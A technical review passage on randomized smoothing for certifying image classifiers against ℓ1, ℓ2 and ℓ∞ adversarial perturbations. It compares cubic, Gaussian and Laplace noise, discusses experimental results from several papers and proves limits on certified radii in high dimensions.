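The requirement is stricter than smoothing needs because it covers every event, including those that start near probability one half, where Gaussian noise is weak. A smoothing certificate at ρ = 0.99 only has to cover events that start at probability 0.01. Such rare events gain probability slowly at first under Gaussian and Laplace noise, while under cubic noise an event gains probability equally fast whether it is rare or common.

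## Training and testing with cubic noise

When Yang and colleagues trained networks on uniform cubic noise, they certified far more images against ℓ1 attacks than with Laplace noise. The larger radius at a given ρ explains only part of this gain. Convolutional networks also classify images more accurately under uniform noise, which raises ρ. The theory of Wulff crystals doesn't predict this higher accuracy.

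### The procedure

For each kind of noise, Yang and colleagues went through the same steps:

1. Pick a noise level σ and convert it to the scale of the noise, such as the half-width of the cube.
2. Train a network on noisy images, drawing new noise each time and keeping the original labels.
3. For each test image, classify 64 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the prediction.
4. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies, count the votes for that class, and compute a lower bound on its probability that fails at most once in a thousand times.
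5. Put the bound into the radius formula for the noise. If the bound is below one half, the image gets no certificate.
6. Compute the certified accuracy at each radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least r.
7. Repeat all this for other values of σ, and at each radius report the best certified accuracy that any of the networks achieved.

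The lower bound in step 4 is the value of ρ at which we would see at least this many votes only one time in a thousand. If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies correctly, the bound is about 0.897. With cubic noise at σ = 1, the certified radius is then 1.38, compared with 1.39 if we knew that ρ was exactly 0.9.

Sampling error reduces the certified radius only slightly for cubic noise, because that radius is linear in ρ. If the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, cutting the number of copies from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 1.73σ to 1.71σ. The same cut lowers it from 3.8σ to 2.5σ for Gaussian noise and from 6.3σ to 3.0σ for Laplace noise. Users with little computing time therefore have an extra reason to prefer cubic noise.

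Because of step 7, the published accuracies come from several networks. The figures for radius 0.5 and radius 4, for example, come from different ones, so someone who deploys a single network will do worse at some radii. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks, with σ from 0.15 to 3.5. Certifying the 10,000 test images with all of them takes about 15 billion network runs. Picking the best σ on the test images inflates the results only a little, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about half a percentage point.

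### Why the cube needs wide noise

Uniform cubic noise can't certify an ℓ1 radius larger than the cube's half-width, so it needs a σ of at least 2.31 to certify a radius of 4. At that minimum σ, the classifier must label every noisy copy correctly. The table shows the ρ an image needs for a certified radius of 4.

| σ | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | impossible | 0.9993 | 0.995 |
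| 2.5 | 0.962 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| 3.0 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| 3.5 | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.901 |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise with σ = 3.5 moves each value by up to 6 in either direction. Averaging one colour channel over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image still leaves an error of about 0.11. It's a little surprising that a network can learn anything from such images.

Yang and colleagues tried σ up to 1.5 for every noise, but up to 3.5 only for cubic noises. The Gaussian and Laplace networks they released with their code stop at σ = 1.25. At that level, Laplace noise needs a ρ of 0.995 to certify a radius of 4, whereas the widest cubic noise needs only 0.83. The comparison at large radii is therefore biased towards cubic noise, because wider Laplace noise might have done better there.

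### The 2020 results

The table gives certified accuracy in percent against ℓ1 attacks. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s and the CIFAR-10 networks are Wide ResNets, both convolutional.

| Data and training | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
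| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training and pre-training | 74 | 62 | 48 | 40 | 33 |

Uniform noise gives the best results at every radius on both datasets. The Laplace rows follow the method of Teng and colleagues, who trained their networks on attacked images. Yang and colleagues got the same accuracy from noisy images alone, so weaker training doesn't put the Laplace baseline at a disadvantage.

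At large radii, though, Laplace noise is a poor baseline on CIFAR-10. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of the test set, and since noise never changes its output, its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius in the table. The Laplace networks fall below this, to 7% at radius 3 and 3% at radius 4. With wide enough noise, a Laplace network could at least have matched the constant classifier, so a fairer gap at radius 4 is at most 8 percentage points (18% against 10%) rather than 15. The results at radii 0.5 and 1 are better evidence, because cubic noise leads there by 9 and 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 without needing unusually large values of σ.

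Stability training replaces the loss in step 2 with the usual loss on the clean image plus a term that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean image and a noisy copy. Yang and colleagues weighted the second term six times as heavily as the first. Stability training added 14 percentage points at radius 4 on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10, but nothing at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They also tried training the smoothed classifier directly, by averaging the network's outputs over several noisy copies before computing the loss, but this was slower and no better.

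Pre-training on small ImageNet pictures raised CIFAR-10 accuracy further, mostly at the smallest and largest radii. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which another network then labelled, also raised it. The tables give these improvements only for uniform noise, so we have to compare the noises using the rows without them. Levine and Feizi later certified more images against ℓ1 attacks by using noise that isn't simply added to the input.

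Cubic noises whose density falls off gradually only matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10, even after tuning. Two noises with other shapes, an exponential with cross-polytope level sets and the fat-tailed Pareto noise, did worse than uniform noise.

This agrees with the prediction that shape matters more than fall-off, but it is a weaker test than it seems. In a cubic noise, given the size of the largest coordinate, the others are uniform up to that size. In 3,072 dimensions that size hardly varies unless the tail is extreme, so a network trained on exponential cubic noise receives nearly the same inputs as one trained on uniform noise. It should reach nearly the same ρ and nearly the same radius for a given ρ, so we can't tell from the match whether cubic noise is good because of the ρ it reaches or because of the radius it gives for that ρ.

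### How much of the gain is geometry

To separate the two causes, Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two simpler networks. One was fully connected, with hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units, so every first-layer unit takes input from the whole image. The other was AlexNet, an early convolutional network whose first-layer units each take input from a small patch.

At any given σ, the fully connected network's training accuracy was the same under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, and so was its test accuracy. AlexNet was much more accurate under uniform noise than under the other two, and the difference was even larger for the Wide ResNet.

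The fully connected network thus comes close to testing the radius formulas alone. Uniform noise still gave it the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin than in the main results. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the gain comes from the larger radius at each ρ, and "much more of it" from how well networks train under the noise.

A second comparison supports the geometric part. Yang and colleagues plotted the share of images certified at radius 0.25 against training accuracy, to compare networks that had trained equally well. Uniform noise gave a clearly larger share except where training accuracy was very close to 1.

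The radius formulas predict this exception. At σ = 0.25, an image needs a ρ of 0.79 under cubic noise to reach radius 0.25, compared with 0.84 under Gaussian noise and 0.88 under Laplace noise. At σ = 0.15, where networks train most accurately, it needs 0.98 under cubic noise but only 0.95 under the other two.

Next they looked at what the convolutional network was exploiting. They picked a fixed rotation W of the 3,072-dimensional input space, which turns each new coordinate into a mixture of all the old ones, and trained Wide ResNets in two ways:

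- With the images rotated and the noise left alone, the network classifies Wx + δ. The advantage of uniform noise shrank but remained.
- With the noise rotated and the images left alone, the network classifies x + Wδ. The advantage disappeared.

The ℓ1 certificates no longer apply after a rotation, so these experiments compare only ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the results to a "synergy" of the architecture, the images and the noise.

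The theorems compare noises at the same ρ, but the Wide ResNet's ρ differs between noises, so the size of uniform noise's lead in the accuracy table doesn't measure how good the Wulff crystal is. The noises still rank in the same order on the fully connected network, where ρ is about the same for each. Cubic noise should therefore help fully connected networks on data without spatial structure, but less than it helps on photographs.

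### Why uniform noise may be easier to see through

Yang and colleagues don't explain the synergy further, but a few calculations suggest a cause. Suppose 100 neighbouring pixels share the same true value, and we want to recover it from noisy copies with σ = 1. Under Gaussian noise, the best method is to average them, which leaves a typical error of 0.10. Under uniform noise, we can instead take the midpoint between the largest and smallest values, which leaves a typical error of only 0.024 because the noise never goes beyond ±1.73. Under Laplace noise, the median does better than the average, with a typical error of about 0.07.

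Whole images show the same effect. If two images differ by 0.05 in each of their 3,072 numbers and the noise has σ = 1, the best possible classifier tells their noisy versions apart about 92% of the time under Gaussian noise. Under uniform noise, the two noise cubes share a fraction (1 − 0.05/3.46)^3072 of their volume, less than one part in 10¹⁹, so the best possible classifier would almost never be wrong.

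The same noise hides an attacker's change well because that change is much smaller in ℓ1 size. The difference between these two images has an ℓ1 size of 154, whereas an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can uncover at most 14% of the cube. Cubic noise is good at masking changes of small ℓ1 size but bad at masking faint changes spread over thousands of pixels. This suits an ℓ1 defence, since differences between real images are usually spread out. In that sense the higher accuracy also has a geometric explanation, though the growth rate Φ does not capture it.

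The rotation experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. Rotating the noise turns the cube, but the difference between two images usually stays spread out across the cube's new axes. In the example, the overlap would typically still be below one part in 10¹⁵, so a perfect classifier would lose almost nothing. The Wide ResNet nevertheless lost its entire advantage.

A likely reason is that the network can no longer detect the sharp edges of the noise. After the rotation, the noise in each pixel is a weighted sum of 3,072 independent uniform values, which is very close to Gaussian. The edges still exist, but only in particular combinations of all the pixels. The first layer of a Wide ResNet combines only 27 numbers at a time (three by three pixels in three colours), so it can use the edges only when they lie along the pixel axes.

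The fully connected network combines all 3,072 numbers from the start. It could learn to single out a few pixels, but its equal accuracy under all three noises suggests that it doesn't. This explanation fits all the results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, for example by checking whether a trained network responds to the extreme values in a patch.

### Noise that differs from pixel to pixel

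*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) reported much higher ℓ1 accuracies and named Laplace noise as the best choice. Its method, UCAN, multiplies the noise in pixel i by a pixel-specific factor σᵢ and adds an offset μᵢ. By a change of variables, if the original noise certifies radius R, the new noise certifies every perturbation whose size is at most R after dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ. The certified radius in the original norm is therefore R times the smallest factor.

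In the strongest version, a small neural network chooses the factors and offsets separately for each image. These are its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84 | 82 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 81 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| Laplace | 75 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 52 | 50 | 46 |

Uniform noise has the highest accuracy up to radius 1.5, Gaussian noise from 2 to 3, and Laplace noise only at 3.5 and 4, so the results don't support a general preference for Laplace noise. The paper also says that Gaussian noise is the most accurate at small and medium radii, citing its 72% at radius 1.5, but uniform noise has 76% there.

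The zeros come from the design, in which Hong and colleagues fixed the variance of every noise at 1 and limited the factors to at most 1. Uniform noise then can't certify a radius above 1.73, however good the network is. With 100,000 samples, Gaussian noise can't certify a radius above 3.8, which explains its zero at radius 4, and Laplace noise can reach 6.3. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by widening the cube for larger radii. At the radii uniform noise could certify, it came first, Gaussian noise second and Laplace noise last, so the results don't conflict with the 2020 ranking.

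The accuracies themselves have a more serious problem, because the network that picks the offsets receives the clean image and can pass information about it to the classifier. Suppose it recognised a cat and added a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s that stands for "cat". The classifier could detect this pattern by multiplying each pixel value by the matching sign and adding up the results. With 3,072 values and noise of σ = 1, the pattern would shift this sum by about 55 standard deviations. The classifier could then label almost every noisy copy "cat", and ρ would be close to 1.

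This would be harmless if the offset chosen for the clean image stayed fixed while the attacker changed the input, as the proof assumes. But a deployed system receives only the altered image and must compute the offset from it. If the alteration makes the small network predict "dog", the system adds the pattern for "dog" and the smoothed classifier outputs "dog". Earlier methods of this type stored the noise settings of certified images to prevent such changes. Hong and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method does not store them.

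They respond to this kind of worry by saying that a certificate always belongs to a particular clean input. That is also true of ordinary smoothing, but there the same noise applies to every input, so the system can classify an attacked image without knowing the original. It is unclear whether UCAN's offsets encode the class in this way, though Hong and colleagues report that the small network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise, which keeps objects recognisable. The problem doesn't affect their simpler versions, which use one fixed pattern of noise for all images.

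### Networks trained without noise

In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tested uniform and Laplace noise on models trained with and without noise. (The "Laplace" in the title is an approximation method, not the noise.) The results show how much smoothing depends on training with noise. The table gives certified ℓ1 accuracy in percent, and the Laplace rows use Teng's method.

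| Data and noise | Trained with noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | yes | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | yes | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | no | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | no | 12.8 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet, uniform | yes | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | yes | 47.1 | 39.7 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
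| ImageNet, uniform | no | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | no | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

When the classifier is trained with noise, the two noises rank in the same order as in 2020, and the figures are close to the original ones. Without noise in training, both fail, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is near 10%, about what a constant classifier gets.

Laplace noise is slightly ahead in these rows, but we can't learn anything useful about the noises from this. The uniform row for CIFAR-10 rises between radius 0.5 and radius 2. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius for one network, or for the best of a fixed set of networks, so the columns must come from different settings or separate runs. The untrained Laplace network also does better than the trained one at radius 3, by 10.2% to 7.1%, which again shows how weak the Laplace baseline is at large radii.

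The paper's own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, needs no training with noise. It runs the network once on the clean image, then uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise would spread the outputs. From this it builds a simple probability distribution over the classes and draws its 100,000 samples from that instead of from the network. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, it scores 82.0% with Laplace noise and 85.0% with uniform noise.

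This calculation uses only the variance of the noise, so uniform and Laplace noise get the same estimate of ρ at equal σ. Any difference between them comes from the radius formulas or the choice of σ. The method doesn't account for a network performing better under one noise than the other, and that difference in performance was the main cause of the gain in 2020.

Its figures also can't be compared with certified accuracies from sampled votes. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the simplified distribution, but not the difference between the linear approximation and the real network. That difference can be large. In the ℓ2 experiments at σ = 0.5, the method reports 85.4% accuracy at radius 0 for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Standard smoothing, which counts the votes of such a network, gets 8.4%. Those votes define the smoothed classifier, so 85.4% is not its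 accuracy. The paper develops its theory only for Gaussian noise and ℓ2, and leaves other noises to future work.

### Diffusion denoisers

Another way to avoid training a classifier on noise is to remove the noise first. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a denoiser, a network that cleans up noisy images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because it applies to any base classifier, including this combination. For ℓ1 attacks, the paper suggests training the denoiser on uniform noise, citing Yang and colleagues, but its experiments cover only ℓ2.

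Since then, diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, have taken over as the denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined one with an off-the-shelf classifier and got the best certified ℓ2 accuracy of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One diffusion model handles every σ, so finding the best accuracy at each radius no longer requires training 15 networks.

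Later work has kept to Gaussian noise and ℓ2. Sun and colleagues build their base classifiers this way. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining differences between denoised and clean images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) find that diffusion-based methods perform very well at small radii but poorly at larger ones, and that they take a lot of computation. No one appears to have published ℓ1 results for cubic noise with a diffusion denoiser.

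The existing models give some protection against ℓ1 attacks, because a Gaussian certificate for ℓ2 holds at the same radius for ℓ1. But the 2022 experiments went only up to σ = 1, where 100,000 samples can't certify a radius above 3.8. Gaussian noise also needs a higher ρ than cubic noise to certify any radius below 1.5σ.

Using these models directly with cubic noise would probably work badly, because networks tend to do best on the noise they were trained on, and diffusion models have been trained only on Gaussian noise. Someone would have to train a new denoiser on uniform noise at many strengths. If sharp edges make uniform noise easier to remove, this denoiser could do better than a Gaussian one at the same σ.

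## Choosing noise for ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Gaussian noise is the best practical choice for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The Wulff crystal for ℓ2 is a ball, which matches the round level sets of Gaussian noise. The crystal for ℓ∞ is too complicated to sample from, but a ball does almost as well in high dimensions. The resulting ℓ∞ radii are tiny, and several proofs from 2020 and 2021 show that changing the noise can't make them much larger.

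### Round noises against ℓ2

The crystal fixes only the shape of the level sets, so Yang and colleagues varied how the density falls off from the center. On CIFAR-10 they tried uniform noise over a ball, exponential noises (including the spiked ones described earlier) and power laws, all with round level sets. None did better than Gaussian noise.

The radius formulas are mostly consistent with this. At d = 3,072, noise with density proportional to e^(−‖x‖₂/λ) has almost exactly the same radius as Gaussian noise, but the radius for uniform noise over a ball falls below the Gaussian radius as ρ rises. The table gives certified ℓ2 radii in units of σ.

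| ρ | Gaussian | Uniform over a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.32 |

Noises that concentrate near the same sphere usually have nearly equal radii, but these two do not because the ball has a sharp edge. As with the uniform cube, an event gains probability equally fast whether it is rare or common, so the radius grows no faster for confident inputs. Even at ρ = 1, it is only 1.35σ.

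None of these noises beat the Gaussian, and the half-space argument from the ℓ1 case explains why. The ℓ2 radius of a symmetric noise can't exceed the ρ-quantile of the noise's component along any direction. If a round noise in thousands of dimensions has nearly constant length, each component is almost exactly Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The radius is then at most about σ·z(ρ), which Gaussian noise attains. Round noise whose length varies a lot can exceed this bound at high ρ, but it does worse near one half.

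### Replacing the ℓ∞ crystal with a ball

For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ crystal is a sum of 2³⁰⁷¹ segments, which is too many to list. Even if we could pick a random point on each segment and add the results, the noise wouldn't be uniform over the crystal, because the choices would mostly cancel and leave a point near the centre. Yang and colleagues describe the crystal's general properties as elusive and tied to open problems about polytopes.

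Before any rescaling, the crystal's farthest corners lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, and its nearest faces, such as x₁ + x₂ = 1, are at distance 1/√2. So the crystal contains a ball of radius 1/√2 and fits inside a ball of radius 1.

In 3,072 dimensions the outer ball has 2¹⁵³⁶ times the volume of the inner one, but their radii still limit how much better than a ball any shape can be. The crystal's extent in a direction n equals the surface energy τ(n), so the energy per unit area always lies between 0.707 and 1. Every shape of volume 1 has at least as much surface area as the ball of volume 1, and each unit of that area has energy at least 0.707. The ball's surface has an average energy of about √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 per unit area in high dimensions. The ball's growth rate is therefore at most 0.798/0.707 ≈ 1.13 times the best possible.

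The actual gap is much smaller, because the energy is close to 0.798 in nearly every direction. Multiplying the coordinates of a typical unit vector by random signs and adding them up gives a nearly Gaussian sum, whose average size hardly depends on the vector. The energy differs noticeably from 0.798 only in directions dominated by a few coordinates.

The table gives the growth rate for a shift along (1, …, 1), divided by √d, for shapes of volume 1.

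| Shape | d = 3 | d = 5 | High d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1.73 | 2.24 | √d |
| Cross-polytope | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.17 |
| Ball | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Wulff crystal | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.65 |

The ball and the crystal have the same limit, √e. Yang and colleagues calculated this value heuristically for the crystal, so they list it and the ball's near-optimality as Claims G.14 and G.15 instead of theorems. They express the crystal's volume through the average absolute determinant of a random matrix with entries ±1, then estimate that average by treating the logarithm of the determinant as normally distributed. They checked the approximation numerically in moderately high dimensions.

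A cruder estimate is enough for a proof. Combining their volume formula with the earlier expression for the crystal's growth rate gives

Φ/√d = √d · (E|det X| / d!)^(1/d).

An error of a factor of d in the average hardly matters after taking the d-th root. The average of (det X)² is exactly d!, and the average of (det X)⁴ is about d²(d!)²/(2e²), from a known exact formula. By Hölder's inequality, E|det X| is at least about 3.8·√(d!)/d, and the limit √e follows. At d = 3,072, the ball's growth rate is within about 0.2% of the crystal's.

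### A worked case

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget r can change every coordinate by r, which moves the input a Euclidean distance of r√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 1.163/√d.

For uniform cubic noise the worst shift also changes every coordinate. The cube has half-width λ = 0.866, and after a shift of r in each coordinate the old and new cubes share a fraction (1 − r/2λ)^d of their volume. The prediction is safe while this fraction stays above 3/2 − ρ = 0.51, so

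R = 2λ(1 − 0.51^(1/d)).

The table compares these and other noises at CIFAR-10's dimension and at that of an ImageNet picture with 224 by 224 pixels.

| Noise | ℓ∞ radius, d = 3,072 | ℓ∞ radius, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.021 | 0.0030 |
| Laplace | 0.015 | 0.0021 |
| Uniform over a ball | 0.012 | 0.0017 |
| Exponential cubic, e^(−‖x‖∞/λ) | 0.0011 | 0.00002 |
| Uniform cubic | 0.0004 | 0.000008 |

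Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so one level is 1/255 ≈ 0.004. The Gaussian certificate covers changes of up to about five levels to every number in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one level on ImageNet. Uniform cubic noise, the best of these against ℓ1 for most ρ, certifies a tenth of a level even on CIFAR-10. The ranking also held in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where noises with round level sets certified more images against ℓ∞ than noises with cubic or cross-polytope level sets.

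A standard benchmark is an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, trained a network for this target with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12. At that σ, an image needs a ρ of 0.99985 to be certified, which is close to the most that 100,000 samples can establish. Their result was the best at that radius up to then, but they ran the experiment to show that smoothing has trouble certifying 70% of images even at such a small radius.

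On ImageNet, 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 3, at which Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images.

### Why another noise would not help much

The suggestion by Cohen and colleagues that other noises might suit other norms works poorly for p above 2, where the guarantees are weak whatever the noise. At a fixed σ, we can see this for ℓ∞ in a few steps:

1. Let u be a unit vector pointing towards a corner of the cube, so that each of its coordinates is ±1/√d. Averaged over all corners, ⟨δ, u⟩² equals ‖δ‖₂²/d, because the cross terms cancel. The average of this over the noise is σ².
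2. So for at least one corner, the noise's component along u has a mean square of at most σ².
3. If the noise is symmetric, the half-space argument limits the certified distance along u to the ρ-quantile of ⟨δ, u⟩. By Chebyshev's inequality, this quantile is at most σ/√(2(1 − ρ)).
4. A move of Euclidean length t along u changes each coordinate by only t/√d.

Therefore, for every symmetric noise,

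R ≤ σ / √(2(1 − ρ)d).

In the worked case this gives 0.064 on CIFAR-10, about three times the Gaussian radius. We can tighten the limit if the noise has nearly constant Euclidean length and no small group of coordinates dominates it. The distribution of ⟨δ, u⟩, averaged over the corners, is then nearly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so for some corner the ρ-quantile is at most about σ·z(ρ). The limit becomes σ·z(ρ)/√d, which is the Gaussian radius. This argument applies to cubic noise, Laplace noise and uniform noise over the ℓ∞ crystal, so even if we could sample from the crystal, it would barely improve on the Gaussian radius at equal σ.

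### A limit on every smoothing scheme

Yang and colleagues prove a more general limit that doesn't mention σ and allows the noise distribution q_x to depend on the input x in any way. Some other condition has to rule out noise so wide that it hides everything, so they define useful smoothing by two requirements:

- **Robustness.** If x and y are closer than ε, any region with probability at least 1/2 + s under q_x has probability at least 1/2 under q_y.
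- **Accuracy.** If x and y are at least 1 apart, some region has probabilities under q_x and q_y that differ by at least a.

Here ε is the certified radius for an input with ρ = 1/2 + s. To meet the accuracy requirement, the noise only has to leave some detectable difference between distant inputs.

The proof treats smoothing as a map from each input x to the distribution q_x. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. Robustness implies that inputs closer than ε go to distributions at most 2s apart, and accuracy implies that inputs at least 1 apart go to distributions at least a apart. The map therefore roughly preserves distances.

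Results on metric embeddings by Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn turn this rough map into a linear map to a space like ℓ1, but with exponent 0.99 instead of 1. The linear map's distortion, the ratio of its largest stretch factor to its smallest, is at most a constant times (s/a)^(1/4)/ε. A large certified radius would therefore imply an embedding with low distortion.

For ℓ∞, a quantity called the cotype constant rules this out. Take vectors x₁, …, x_n, give each a random sign, and add them up. The cotype-2 constant C₂ of a norm is the smallest C for which

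E‖±x₁ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C) · √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)

always holds. In the target space, C₂ stays bounded however many dimensions there are, because random sums are always fairly long. In ℓ∞ they can be short. If we add the d unit steps along the axes with any signs, the sum has ℓ∞ size 1, while the square root on the right is √d, so C₂ is at least √d. A linear map from ℓ∞ to the target space must stretch some vectors much more than others to make up for this, and its distortion is at least a constant times C₂.

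It follows that, when s/a is small enough,

ε ≤ K · (s/a)^(1/4) / C₂

for some constant K. For the ℓp norm, C₂ grows as max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)). With s and a fixed, the certified radius is therefore at most a constant times

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For ℓ∞, the upper bound on the certified radius scales as 1/√d, where d is the dimension. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the bound scales as a constant, so certified radii can't grow with the dimension but need not shrink. Gaussian noise attains these rates for every ℓp norm, so a better noise could only improve the constant factor.

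### Other versions of the limit

Two other groups found related limits at about the same time. Blum and colleagues ask how large the noise must be to guarantee a given radius for every base classifier. If the radius is ε and the top class leads the runner-up by g, then for p of at least 2

E‖δ‖₂² ≥ (ε² · d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − g)/g².

For ℓ∞, the variance per pixel therefore has to grow in proportion to d, and they show that this holds for at least 99% of the pixels. Their proof also uses directions towards the corners of a cube. They find at least d/2 that are at right angles to one another and show that the noise must be spread out along each.

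The rate matches Yang and colleagues', but the constants are too loose for practical use, and Blum and colleagues didn't try to optimise them. With ρ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the inequality permits an ℓ∞ radius of 1.77, which is more than the whole brightness range. Blum and colleagues also conclude that noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates must be heavy-tailed, but their theorem only requires a certain amount of probability beyond one particular distance, which a wide enough Gaussian has.

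*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noises with independent, identically distributed coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls as d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. It also proves stricter limits for some noises, including uniform noise over a cube, whose ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/d, as in the worked case.

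Yang and colleagues consider Blum and colleagues' theorem only indirect evidence, because it bounds the size of the noise and not its usefulness for classification. They describe Kumar and colleagues' theorem as less general than their own, because it covers only certain noises.

In 2021, Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, in *Completing the Picture*, extended the limit to a much larger family of noises. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates their ℓ2 bound for any continuous noise that is symmetric around the origin. Apart from a tiny correction, it is

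R < (5/√d) · L(ρ),

where L(ρ) is the radius of the Euclidean ball that contains a fraction ρ of the noise. This looks as if ℓ2 radii must also shrink with dimension, but noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, and the bound is roughly 5σ in any high dimension. In the worked case it is 2.57 on CIFAR-10, compared with the 1.16 that Gaussian noise certifies.

Varying the noise between inputs doesn't avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues' theorem already covers this case, and Súkeník (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that in high dimensions the noise variance can change only slowly, in relative terms, from one input to the next. These limits don't apply to methods that use more information than ρ. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) presents one such method, which *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing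 from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes as the only solution proposed until then that came with proofs.

### Does resolution matter?

For ℓ∞, the accuracy requirement that Yang and colleagues call "very mild" is more demanding than they suggest. Two images are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if a single pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the requirement is that some classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. A useful image classifier doesn't need to do this, because images of different classes usually differ in many pixels.

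Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 by replacing each pixel with a block of 49 copies. The dimension rises from 3,072 to 150,528. A classifier can first average each block of the noisy image, which divides the noise's standard deviation by 7. We can therefore raise σ from 0.5 to 3.5 without losing accuracy, and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 3.5 × 2.326/388 ≈ 0.021, the same as before. The single-pixel requirement would rule out this scaling in the limit, because noise that grows with resolution eventually hides any one pixel.

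A higher resolution doesn't by itself reduce the ℓ∞ radius, which falls as 1/√d only if σ has to stay the same. How far σ can rise on real images is an empirical question. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* points out that certified ℓ2 radii have so far not increased on datasets with larger images, which leaves the ℓ∞ radii small. ImageNet is also harder than an enlarged CIFAR-10, since it has a thousand classes and some of them differ only in fine detail.

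### Certifying several norms at once

An attacker may not keep to one norm. Gaussian noise gives certificates for all three norms from a single estimate of ρ. Uniform cubic noise can improve the ℓ1 radius, but it gives almost no protection against ℓ2 attacks.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, combine the two noises. They smooth one network twice, with Gaussian and with uniform noise, and merge the answers:

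- If both smoothed classifiers give the same label, the combined classifier returns it, with the larger of the two radii for each norm.
- If only one of them is confident enough to answer, the combined classifier uses its label and radii.
- If they give different labels, or neither is confident, it abstains.

On CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise at σ = 0.65 to Gaussian noise at σ = 0.60 raised the mean certified ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783. The mean ℓ2 radius stayed at 0.742, and ordinary accuracy rose from 59.3% to 60.3%.

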